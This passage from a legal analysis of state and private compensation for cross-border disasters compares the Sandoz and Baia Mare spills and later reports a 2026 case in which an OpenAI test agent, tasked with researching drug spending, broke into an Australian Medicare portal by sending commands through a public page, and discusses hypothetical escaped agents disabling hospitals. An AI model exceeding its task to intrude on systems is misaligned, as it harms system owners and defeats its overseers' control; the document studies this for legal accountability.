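On 1 November 1986 a warehouse owned by the Swiss chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel. Water used to fight the fire washed at least 10 tonnes of pesticides and other chemicals into the Rhine. The pollution killed eels for about 400 kilometres downstream, and waterworks in West Germany and the Netherlands stopped drawing from the river.

France, West Germany and the Netherlands all had grounds to complain to Switzerland. A 1976 treaty on chemical pollution of the Rhine required its members to warn each other of accidents immediately, and the downstream governments considered the Swiss warnings late and incomplete. They could also have argued that Swiss officials had failed to supervise the warehouse, which had no basin to catch contaminated water.

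Switzerland's neighbours and their citizens sought money from Sandoz rather than from Switzerland. The company was rich, did not dispute that the chemicals were its own, and promised early on to pay. Swiss law also made water polluters liable without proof of fault, so Sandoz had little to gain from a trial. It settled with governments, waterworks and fishing interests for tens of millions of Swiss francs and paid for research on the river's recovery. The Swiss state paid its neighbours no compensation.

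### The Baia Mare spill, 2000

On 30 January 2000 a dam failed at a gold-processing plant near Baia Mare in Romania. About 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide flowed through smaller rivers into the Tisza in Hungary and then into the Danube in Yugoslavia. Hungary collected more than 1,000 tonnes of dead fish.

The plant belonged to Aurul, a joint venture between the Australian company Esmeralda Exploration and a Romanian state mining company. A European Union task force found that the site was badly designed and that the Romanian authorities had accepted the design. These findings were useful evidence for a claim that Romania had failed to exercise due diligence.

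Hungary considered action against Romania but sued only the operator, in a Hungarian court, for about 29 billion forints (roughly 100 million dollars at the time). Yugoslavia never brought the international case its environment minister had promised. Esmeralda, the parent company, went into administration within two months of the spill. The operator changed its name and later went bankrupt, and Hungary could not collect. Most of the loss therefore stayed with the Hungarian state and the people who made their living from the river.

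### Testing the explanations

Lawyers usually give five reasons why states seldom claim compensation. Governments rarely publish their own reasons, so the ratings below are judgments based on each government's circumstances.

| Explanation | Chernobyl | Sandoz | Baia Mare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No court with jurisdiction | Strong | Weak for the Netherlands | Strong against Romania, weak against the operator |
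| Unclear law | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Fear of a precedent | Strong for states with reactors | Strong for West Germany and France | Weak |
| Wider relations | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Quicker private settlement | None available | Strong | Hungary sued, but the operator could not pay |

The simplest explanation, the lack of a court, does not cover every case. The Soviet Union had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and Romania did so only in 2015, too late for Hungary to sue it over the spill. Switzerland and the Netherlands, however, had both accepted the court's jurisdiction before 1986, so the Dutch government could probably have sued Switzerland, but it chose not to.

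Unclear law mattered most after Chernobyl, because no nuclear liability convention bound the Soviet Union and governments disagreed about whether a state could be liable without fault. The Rhine treaty was clearer about the duty to warn, but a claim for late warning would have covered only the losses that an earlier warning could have prevented. The Netherlands would still have had to prove a failure of supervision to recover the rest.

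Fear of setting a precedent could explain why Britain, France, Sweden and West Germany made no claim over Chernobyl, since all four had reactors of their own in 1986. It does not explain why Austria, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, which had no nuclear power stations, made no claim either. On the Rhine, West Germany and France had little interest in a rule that the upstream state must pay. The West German chemical company BASF spilled a herbicide into the river a few weeks after the Sandoz fire, and French potash mines had been discharging salt into it for decades. The Netherlands, at the end of the river, had far less to fear from such a rule, and the Sandoz settlements probably explain its restraint better.

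It is harder to test whether wider relations deter claims, because they affect every dispute between neighbours. Finland traded heavily with the Soviet Union and used Soviet-designed reactors. Western governments were negotiating with Moscow on arms control and needed its cooperation to find out what had happened at the plant. Romania began talks on joining the European Union two weeks after the cyanide spill, while Hungary was already negotiating its own membership. Hungary could expect stricter rules on Romanian mines through the EU without going to court.

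Private settlement best explains the Sandoz case, but it depends on a company that accepts responsibility and can afford to pay. Hungary also sought compensation from a company, but the company ran out of money.

Governments also responded to all three disasters by making new rules, which the five explanations leave out. The Soviet Union and Western states adopted treaties on nuclear accident notification and assistance within five months of Chernobyl. The Rhine states agreed on a clean-up programme that brought salmon back to the river, and the European Union tightened its rules on mining waste. A government may not want to demand money from another state while asking it to accept new duties. New rules also protect against future accidents, but they do not compensate people who have already lost money.

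### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November.

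The agent did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found that it could make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

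OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

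Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had known about the breach for weeks by then.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. He also complained about the delay and said there would obviously be legal consequences. A government taskforce began examining whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

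On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying anyone, but conceded it should have reported what it knew much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This is a serious problem for any compensation scheme, because a victim cannot claim for an intrusion that only the developer knows about.

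OpenAI's agents had obtained data from at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on reviewing past agent activity. That may well be more than Australia could have proved in damages.

On 10 November the cabinet accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on developers. Developers would have to report cybersecurity incidents quickly and allow independent checks of their models.

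The review also suggested a new crime of failing to prevent harm, for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing it. The government has so far agreed only to consider changes to criminal law, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The measures it has announced cover reporting, testing and punishment, and none would give victims a new right to compensation.

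### Did Australia claim anything?

By the start of December 2026, Australia had not announced a claim for compensation against OpenAI or the United States. Albanese had complained to a company's chief executive, but under Article 43 of the 2001 articles, a state that wants to hold another state responsible must notify that state of its claim. Australia could still do this, since it has not waived any claim.

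Nobody has prosecuted OpenAI either. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. The portal belonged to a government agency, so the government could have made that report itself.

The most convincing reason is that the harm was small. Albanese called the direct effects minor, and the main visible costs were staff time for the investigation and repairs. Like Costa Rica, Australia would have struggled to recover its officials' regular salaries.

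Unclear law explains the lack of a prosecution better than the lack of a civil claim. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that prosecutors would have to prove the fault of a person or company, which is very difficult when the agent did something nobody foresaw. A negligence claim does not require intent, and the law firm Mallesons says organisations in Australia will often be liable for what their AI agents do. The government could probably have sued OpenAI for its costs, even if the sum was too small to justify a lawsuit.

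Australia's wider relations also discouraged a claim. The government wants American AI companies to invest in the country, and its cybersecurity agencies want developers to train models there so that officials gain more influence over them. Australia was already in dispute with Washington over its rules for social media companies. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had entered American government sites too, which would have made a claim against the United States look odd.

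Australia may fear setting a precedent, although no official has mentioned this. If OpenAI or Anthropic trained and tested models in Australia, the country would be in State B's position whenever an agent escaped. Australia was also the home state of Esmeralda when the company caused damage abroad in the Baia Mare spill, and Hungary did not pursue the Australian government.

The lack of a court with jurisdiction probably mattered little. The United States would not have consented to a case at the International Court of Justice, but Australia never asked it to. Australia has sued a friendly government there before. In 1973 it brought a case against France over fallout from nuclear tests in the Pacific, which the court ended the following year because France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere. Australia wanted the tests to end and did not ask for compensation, much as it now wants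 developers to report incidents and submit to checks.

A government that let a minor breach pass might react very differently if patients had died. The Australian case is therefore better evidence of how governments deal with small incidents than of what the twenty states would do after losing $10 billion. Chernobyl, for which no state claimed compensation, is the closer comparison because the losses were large and spread over many countries.

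### The invented example if governments hold back

If the twenty states behaved as Western Europe did after Chernobyl, each would compensate its own hospitals and households and recover nothing from State A or State B. Even after the company paid its 2 billion dollars, the uncompensated loss would average 400 million dollars per state.

Suppose one of these states then considered a claim against State A for its remaining 400 million dollars. If its lawyers saw a 10 percent chance of winning half of that, the claim would be worth about 20 million dollars. If the state exported 10 billion dollars of goods a year to State A, a 1 percent fall in those sales would cost its companies 100 million dollars in revenue in one year. This comparison is crude, since lost revenue is not lost profit and State A might not retaliate, but it shows why a finance ministry could advise against claiming.

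Claiming becomes more worthwhile if all twenty states act together. Their combined claim would be worth about 400 million dollars on the same odds, they could share the legal costs, and State A would find it harder to punish twenty trading partners than one.

A Sandoz-style settlement would be quick, but the company, perhaps with State A's encouragement, might offer the 2 billion only if the injured states gave up all claims against State A and State B. Accepting would prevent them from recovering the other 8 billion, so the states should try to settle only their claims against the company.

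An outcome like Baia Mare's would be worse. If the company went bankrupt and lenders with prior rights took 1.5 billion of the 2 billion dollars, victims would share the remaining 500 million and recover 5 cents per dollar of losses.

Each injured state could at least send State A and State B a written notice reserving its claim. Such a notice costs almost nothing and would let the state pursue the claim later if new evidence appeared, for example from the company's logs.

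## Suing foreign developers and foreign states in national courts

Hospitals and households can sue the developer, or even a foreign state, in a national court without waiting for their governments to make a claim or getting a diplomat's approval. But they need a court that will hear the case and, if they win, another that will seize the defendant's assets.

### Choosing a court

The safest place to sue a company is its home country. In the United States, courts in the state where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters can hear any claim against it. Because several leading developers are based in California, victims from any country could sue them there.

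Many victims would prefer to sue at home. Within the European Union, they can sue an EU company either where the harmful act took place or where the damage occurred. English courts can accept a claim against a foreign company if the damage occurred in England, the claim has a reasonable chance of success and England is the proper place for the trial.

American courts are stricter about foreign defendants. The claimant normally has to show that the company deliberately directed its conduct at the state where it is being sued. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and disabled a hospital in Ohio, the company could argue that it had not directed them at Ohio.

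A hospital that subscribes to the developer's products may be in a worse legal position than one that never did business with the developer, because the subscriber may have agreed to arbitration or a cap on damages.

Victims who sue in their own countries can still get evidence through American courts. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1782, federal judges can order a person or company in their district to hand over documents for use in a foreign lawsuit. An Australian hospital could therefore ask a federal court in California for a developer's logs. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, but few other rules give foreign victims access to those records.

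### Whose law applies

Under EU rules, a court usually applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if the cause was elsewhere. American courts weigh several connections, such as where the injury and the conduct occurred. A California judge might therefore apply Australian law to an Australian hospital's claim and Kenyan law to a Kenyan one.

The choice of law can decide the case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and does not require victims to prove negligence. Tran sees it as a sign that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for people to prove AI harm. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital company could not use it for its own losses. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and an agent that escaped from an internal test was probably never on the market.

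Many businesses would struggle to recover lost income under California law. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that shops near a large gas leak could not recover it in negligence, because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. Shops that closed during a power cut would face the same objection.

Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, expects courts to handle disputes over AI hardware fairly predictably but sees much more uncertainty over software, because existing rules often fit intangible and autonomous systems badly.

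### When a court sends the case elsewhere

Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, American and English courts can decline a case if a court in another country is available and clearly more suitable.

The best-known example is the litigation over the Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. The Indian parliament gave the government the exclusive right to represent the victims. The government sued Union Carbide in New York and argued that Indian courts could not cope with a case of that size. In May 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed the case because the plant, the victims and most of the witnesses and records were in India.

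Keenan's conditions required Union Carbide to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts, give up any defence that the claims were too late, promise to pay an Indian judgment, and disclose documents under American rules. An appeals court removed the last two conditions in 1987. India had claimed more than 3 billion dollars but settled for 470 million in 1989. More than 500,000 people eventually received compensation, so the settlement was worth less than 1,000 dollars per person at its original value.

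A developer sued in its home country would find it harder to have an AI case dismissed in favour of a foreign court. The engineers, logs and safety records would be close to the court, and because the victims would be spread over many countries, there would be no obvious alternative. However, the US Supreme Court held in 1981 that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American claimant's, and said that less favourable law abroad is not normally a reason to keep the case.

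English courts have recently been more willing to hear claims over disasters abroad. In 2015 a mining dam near Mariana in Brazil collapsed and killed 19 people. More than 600,000 claimants joined a lawsuit in England against the mining group BHP, which owned half of the company that ran the dam. The High Court dismissed the case in 2020, but the Court of Appeal revived it two years later. In November 2025 the High Court held BHP liable under Brazilian law and left the amount of damages for later. The precedent is encouraging for victims of an AI developer with a parent company in London, although the decision on liability alone took seven years.

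### Taking a judgment abroad

Victims who win in a country where the developer has no assets have to ask a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. The oil company Chevron, which had no assets in the country where it lost, has avoided paying a 9.5 billion dollar judgment.

Residents of the Ecuadorian Amazon sued Texaco in New York in 1993 over oil pollution. Texaco, which Chevron later bought, argued that the case belonged in Ecuador and agreed to accept the jurisdiction of its courts. The American courts dismissed the case, and the residents sued again in Ecuador. In 2011 a court there ordered Chevron to pay about 18 billion dollars. Ecuador's highest court removed the punitive damages in 2013, which cut the award to 9.5 billion.

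Chevron had no significant assets left in Ecuador, so the claimants tried to collect elsewhere. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that their American lawyer had obtained the judgment through fraud and bribery, and barred them from enforcing it in the United States. Courts in Brazil and Argentina refused to recognise it. Canadian courts agreed to consider the claim but held that Chevron's Canadian subsidiary did not have to pay its parent's debts. The claimants have collected nothing from Chevron.

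The fraud makes this case unusual, but two of the obstacles would also arise without it. A company can argue for a foreign court and then resist that court's judgment, and plaintiffs usually cannot collect from its subsidiaries' assets.

Judgments are especially hard to enforce abroad when the defendant never appeared in court. An American company won a default judgment of about $2.6 million in Ohio against a Chinese woman over allegedly counterfeit masks. According to Solicitors Journal's *High Court sets aside default judgement over unenforceable Ohio ruling* (2026), an English judge treated that judgment as a nullity in 2026 because the woman had neither been in the United States when the case began nor submitted to its courts. An AI developer with no assets in the injured states would have good reason to ignore a lawsuit there, since appearing to defend itself could make the judgment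 enforceable in England.

Courts in American states generally enforce foreign money judgments, but they refuse if the foreign court lacked proper jurisdiction over the defendant, and they can refuse if there was fraud. Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity.

### What the Hague Judgments Convention adds

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to enforce each other's civil judgments without reopening the merits. It entered into force in September 2023 and binds Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay and every EU member except Denmark. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed, so the convention does not require either country to enforce a foreign judgment against an AI developer.

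It also excludes, among other subjects, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, most competition claims, cross-border marine pollution, and nuclear damage, for which the nuclear conventions already provide a single court. The Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation could not have used it, even if the United States had been a member.

The convention does not exclude judgments about an attack on a hospital, but it covers them only if they meet one of several tests. The test for death, physical injury and damage to tangible property requires that the act that directly caused the harm occurred in the country whose court gave the judgment. It is not enough that the damage occurred there. If agents on servers in State B disabled a hospital in Kenya, a judgment from State B's courts would therefore qualify more easily than one from Kenya's. Kenyan lawyers could argue that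 the agents acted inside the hospital's computers, but no court has settled the point.

A judgment also qualifies if it comes from the defendant's home country, or if the defendant argued the merits without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. Victims who plan to collect under the convention should therefore usually sue where the developer or its servers are.

### Suing a foreign state

The exceptions to sovereign immunity vary by country. The two that matter most for AI are for commercial activity and for injury or property damage in the country where the victim sues.

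| Law | Commercial activity | Injury and property damage |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1976 | Covers acts abroad with a direct effect in the US | Damage must occur in the US, and courts also require the whole wrongful act to occur there |
| Britain, 1978 | Covers commercial transactions | An act or omission in Britain must cause the harm |
| UN convention, 2004 | Covers commercial transactions | At least part of the act must occur in the country, and the person responsible must have been there |
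| China, in force 2024 | Covers acts abroad with a direct effect in China | The state's conduct in China must cause the harm |

In the United States, a court judges whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. Buying boots for an army is commercial because any customer can buy boots, so the seller can sue the government over an unpaid bill. Ordering the army to march, however, is an exercise of public power.

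The UN convention would give states common rules, but it needs 30 parties and has not entered into force. China signed it in 2005 without ratifying it, and the United States never signed. Its rule on injuries would exclude almost all remote attacks, because the person who launched one would be in another country.

In Germany v. Italy (2012), the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 3 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi forced labour and massacres sue Germany in Italian courts. It reasoned that immunity determines only whether a court may hear a case, not whether the conduct was lawful. Neither the gravity of the crimes nor the victims' lack of any other remedy removed Germany's immunity. If State A's army caused deaths in twenty countries, its lawyers would cite both points, though the court's ruling on injuries covered only those caused by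 armed forces in wartime.

A foreign state's assets have separate protection. Claimants had registered a charge over Villa Vigoni, a German cultural centre in Italy, and the court held that this was also unlawful, because Germany used the building for public purposes and had not agreed to the charge. Most countries give similar protection to foreign states' ships, embassies and central bank reserves. Italy's Constitutional Court refused to apply the 2012 ruling, and in 2022 Italy created a fund of about 55 million euros to pay the victims, so the money again came from their own government.

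### Why hacking is hard to fit

The closest precedents for a suit over AI agents concern spyware. In Doe v. Ethiopia, an American citizen in Maryland claimed that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with the FinSpy program and recorded his calls for months. A federal appeals court in Washington held in 2017 that Ethiopia was immune because the whole wrongful act had not taken place in the United States. The damage had occurred in Maryland, but the government had formed its plan and sent the infected file from abroad.

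This rule would defeat nearly every claim over agents that a foreign government runs from foreign servers. The commercial exception would not help much against an intelligence service. In 2020 a federal appeals court in California held that Qatar was immune from a suit over hacked emails, partly because commercial actors do not typically conduct clandestine surveillance. Bills in Congress would add an exception for cyberattacks, but none has become law.

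A British court reached the opposite result on similar facts. Two Bahraini dissidents living in London, Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, claimed that Bahrain had put FinSpy on their laptops in 2011, causing them psychiatric injury. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal held that interfering with a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain, and it treated psychiatric harm as personal injury. Bahrain then sought to appeal to the Supreme Court.

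The British reading suits AI cases better, because patients who died when a hospital's systems failed would clearly count as injured. It is less clear whether a wiped but undamaged computer is "tangible property". A power company with corrupted software and no broken equipment might have no claim.

Companies that work for foreign governments have less protection in American courts than the governments themselves. WhatsApp sued the Israeli firm NSO Group in 2019 for using its Pegasus spyware to reach about 1,400 phones and other devices. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of its government customers. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2021 because NSO was neither a state nor a state agency, and the case went ahead.

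In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for the cost of dealing with NSO's attack on 1,400 devices, plus $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, and NSO appealed. The case is a warning that a successful claim may recover little without punitive damages.

A private developer that attacked hospitals on a government's instructions could be sued in the United States, even if international law also attributed its conduct to that government. British law is less certain to allow such a suit, because it gives immunity to a separate body that exercises a state's sovereign authority.

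### Missouri v. China

Missouri has gone further than almost any other claimant in suing a foreign state over a cross-border catastrophe. In April 2020 it sued China, the Chinese Communist Party, three national ministries, Hubei province, the city of Wuhan, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences over the Covid-19 pandemic. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* lists Missouri's four claims as public nuisance, abnormally dangerous activity, allowing the virus to spread and hoarding protective equipment.

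The district court dismissed all four of Missouri's claims in 2022 because China was immune. In January 2024 a divided appeals court revived the hoarding claim. It reasoned that hoarding masks was commercial activity, because private companies can do it too, and that Missouri had alleged a direct effect in the United States. The other three claims stayed barred. They most resemble a claim over escaped AI agents, because they accused a government of running a dangerous activity and letting it get out of control.

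China did not appear. American law still required Missouri to prove its case with "evidence satisfactory to the court", but the judge accepted the state's unchallenged evidence as true. Just before the hearing, Missouri also changed the legal basis of its claim from ordinary negligence to competition law, which allows triple damages. On 7 March 2025 the court awarded 24.5 billion dollars. U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Missouri v PRC* (2025) gives the calculation:

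| Item | Amount (US$) |
|---|---|
| Lost tax revenue, 2020 to 2051 | 8,040,000,000 |
| Extra spending on protective equipment | 122,941,819 |
| Total before tripling | 8,162,941,819 |
| Judgment | 24,488,825,457 |

More than 98 percent of the loss was an economist's estimate of lost tax revenue, much of it in future years. Transnational Litigation Blog calls these figures "fanciful" and notes that the judge did not discuss causation. Missouri was among the last states to tell residents to stay at home, which could also have affected its economy. The judge treated all nine defendants as one group, although local officials may have hidden information from Beijing. A defendant that had appeared in court could have raised each of these points. The International Court of Justice, which rejected most of Costa Rica's much smaller claim, would probably have accepted some of them.

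Missouri has found it harder to collect the money than to win it. Its attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, threatened to seize Chinese-owned farmland. According to The Independent's *Missouri plans to seize assets to make China pay* (2025), Chinese interests owned about 44,000 acres in Missouri, or 0.1 percent of the state's land. But Missouri can take only property that belongs to the nine defendants, and a pork company owned by a private Chinese group is not one of them.

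Property that does belong to the Chinese state is immune unless the state used it for the commercial activity behind the claim, in this case hoarding masks. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) cannot identify any asset that would qualify. The rule is looser for the Wuhan Institute and the Academy of Sciences, which are separate agencies. If they do business in the United States, Missouri could seize any property they own there.

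Missouri has a different problem with those two because it served them the court papers by email. China objects to postal service under the treaty on serving documents abroad, and Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* considers the judgment against them void for that reason. Other courts may agree. Cross-Border Counselor LLP's *Chinese E-Commerce Sellers File Class Action* (2026), a press release for sellers fighting similar judgments, reports that a federal appeals court in Chicago has held email service on Chinese defendants invalid. In November 2025, Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to only six of the nine defendants, leaving out the Communist Party and both agencies.

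In April 2025 the city of Wuhan and the two agencies responded to the lawsuit by suing Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court, seeking about 356 billion yuan (50 billion dollars) and an apology. Fortune (2025) reports that Missouri's current attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, called the suit a "stalling tactic". The court had begun hearing the case by early November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears Covid-19 defamation case against US state of Missouri*.

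By then, two of the defendants, Hubei province and the Academy of Sciences, had hired the American law firm White & Case and asked the judge to throw out the judgment, according to Chiang Rai Times' *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling* (2026). Missouri replied that they were years too late. More than six years after Missouri sued, nobody has reported that it has collected any money.

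Mississippi won a similar default judgment for more than $25 billion in November 2025. Most of the award was a $1,000 penalty for each of about 20.8 million masks, gloves and other items, although federal law bars punitive damages against foreign states. Mississippi dropped the Academy of Sciences from its case after the academy hired a lawyer.

Large default judgments against states are easy to announce but may be worth nothing. They also invite other countries to do the same. Transnational Litigation Blog quotes the lawyer Ted Folkman, who asks whether Americans would accept a Chinese court's judgment against the United States for keeping Covid vaccines for its own people. The US government might well worry about setting the same precedent for AI, since many of the companies whose agents could escape are American.

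### The invented example with a private developer

Suppose the victims in the twenty states all sue the company in their own courts, and it has $300 million of assets in those states and $1.7 billion in State A. If the company ignores the lawsuits, the victims can win by default and seize the $300 million, which is 3 cents for each dollar of loss. If State A's courts refuse to recognise the judgments, the victims get no more.

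The victims would do better to sue in State A. The company's engineers and logs are there, and the courts there could reach nearly all of the 2 billion dollars. If the victims proved negligence, they would recover up to 20 cents on the dollar, or 15 cents after paying lawyers a quarter of the proceeds. The company would probably file for bankruptcy before the first judgment. Bankruptcy would delay payment but stop the quickest claimants from taking everything, because the court would divide the money among creditors of the same rank.

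State B's courts would be a reasonable second choice if both states were parties to the Hague Judgments Convention. Because the agents ran on servers in State B, the convention would require State A to enforce a State B judgment for deaths, injuries and damaged equipment. Victims who had lost only income or data could not rely on the convention.

If an unknown person used an open-weight model in an attack, the only defendants victims could find would be the model's developer and the company that rented out the servers. The victims would have to prove that the developer or the company was careless, even though neither took part in the attack.

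### The invented example with a state-owned developer

If State A owns 60 percent of the company, the maximum is still 2 billion dollars, because courts generally treat a state-owned company as separate from its owner and do not make the state pay the company's debts.

The company would also be harder to sue in some countries. American law treats a company as a state agency if a foreign state directly owns a majority of it, and the company is then immune unless an exception applies. The exception for injuries would not apply, for the same reason as in Doe v. Ethiopia. Victims could instead argue that testing an AI product for sale is commercial activity with a direct effect on American hospitals, an argument that is plausible but untested. A suit in Britain would be simpler, because a state-owned company is immune there only when it exercises sovereign authority.

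If the claim succeeded, a court could seize the company's own property within the court's territory. If the company had 500 million dollars of data centres and bank accounts in the twenty states, and State A's courts protected the rest of its property, victims would recover 5 cents on the dollar.

Victims would have their weakest case in national courts if State A's army ran the test itself, even though the rules on attribution would then give the injured governments their strongest claim. Testing a military system is an exercise of public power, so the commercial exception to immunity does not apply, and American judges would dismiss the injury claims because the test took place abroad. Victims in Britain might get past immunity by relying on the Bahrain ruling, but they could then recover only from property that State A owned there and used for commerce.

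## Human rights obligations across borders and the right to a remedy

A state that is immune in the victims' own courts can still lose a case before an international human rights court if it has accepted that court's authority by treaty. Individuals can bring these cases themselves. Human rights treaties also require governments to protect people from dangerous private activities, so victims would not have to show that State A ran the AI agents. But the treaties protect only people within a state's "jurisdiction", and the patients in the invented example were in other countries.

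### Where the duties usually stop

In human rights treaties, jurisdiction means a state's authority over people, not a court's power to hear a case. Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires each member state to secure the rights of everyone within its jurisdiction, which nearly always means everyone in its territory.

The European Court of Human Rights recognises two main exceptions. A state that controls foreign territory, as Turkey does in northern Cyprus, owes duties to the people who live there. A state also owes duties to people its agents hold abroad, for example in a military prison. State A would control neither the injured countries nor their patients. In 2001 the court refused to hear relatives of people killed when NATO bombed Serbia's state broadcaster, because bombing a city from the air did not bring the victims within the attackers' jurisdiction. A software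 attack probably wouldn't either.

A 2023 judgment is slightly more helpful. Two men living outside Britain complained that British intelligence had intercepted their communications, and the court held that Britain owed them a duty to respect their privacy because it had searched their data in Britain. People whose medical records the agents copied to servers in State B might make a similar argument. The argument would not cover patients who died in a hospital abroad, because the harm to them happened there.

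### When an activity at home harms people abroad

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broader view in 2017, after Colombia asked what states owe to people who might be harmed by environmental damage in the Caribbean. According to PILA's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognises liability of states* (2018), the court held that a state exercises jurisdiction when it has "effective control over the activities carried out that caused the harm". ASIL's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights' Advisory Opinion on the Environment* explains that the activity must be causally linked to the violation and that the state must be able to prevent the harm.

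This changes what a victim has to prove. A Kenyan patient's family would need to show that State A controlled the company's test, rather than the patient. That is much easier, because State A can license, inspect or close a company in its territory.

The court also called jurisdiction over people abroad exceptional and said that judges should interpret it restrictively. That is hard to reconcile with its new test, since under that test a government controls almost every factory and data centre on its territory. The real limits on jurisdiction are causation and the seriousness of the damage.

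The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child followed this approach in Sacchi (2021). Sixteen children had complained that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were doing too little about climate change. The committee accepted that the five states could owe duties to children abroad, because they controlled the sources of the emissions and could reasonably foresee the harm. But it rejected the complaint because the children had not first sued in those states' courts. The children argued that sovereign immunity might block a lawsuit, but a state cannot normally claim that immunity in its own courts.

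In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in the same way. Six young people from Portugal had brought a case against their own country and 32 others. The court's *Grand Chamber decision Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) confirms that they were within Portugal's jurisdiction because they lived there. According to University College Cork's *Agostinho v Portugal*, the court found no grounds for extending jurisdiction to the other states, and the claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

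Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) describes the *Duarte Agostinho* decision as consistent with the European Court of Human Rights' earlier cases but at odds with the Inter-American Court and the UN child rights committee. One practical reason for the court's refusal to extend jurisdiction is that a different ruling could have brought climate cases from around the world to Strasbourg, according to Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision*.

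Claimants in an AI case could reply that their claim is much narrower because it involves one company, one test and a known set of hospitals. The court would probably still reject the claim. It objected to making a state answerable to people abroad merely because decisions at home affect them, and that objection also applies to a regulator's failure to stop an AI test.

Both the Inter-American Court and the International Court of Justice published opinions on climate change in July 2025. The Inter-American Court recognised a right to a healthy climate and asked states to supervise companies' emissions with heightened care. A narrow majority of its judges also held that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends. The International Court of Justice held that a healthy environment is a precondition for many human rights,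 but it did not settle how far human rights treaties protect people abroad. A claimant in an AI case would therefore still depend on the Inter-American Court's 2017 test, which binds no state directly because the court announced it in an advisory opinion.

### The argument that states must regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Experts disagree about whether AI could end humanity, but under this principle their disagreement does not excuse a government for doing nothing.

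They then argue that the precautionary principle applies outside environmental law and creates a duty to act. Finally, they connect this duty to the right to life, partly because it might be hard to find an international tribunal that could hear a claim based on precaution alone, while human rights courts and committees already hear complaints.

The weakest step in Druzin and colleagues' argument is applying the precautionary principle to AI. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use the principle, as does the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, and European Union courts apply it to public health. But a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law, and the scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that it covered only the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge both views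 in their footnotes. Most of their examples come from treaties in which states agreed to be cautious about a particular hazard, and states have made no such agreement about AI extinction risk.

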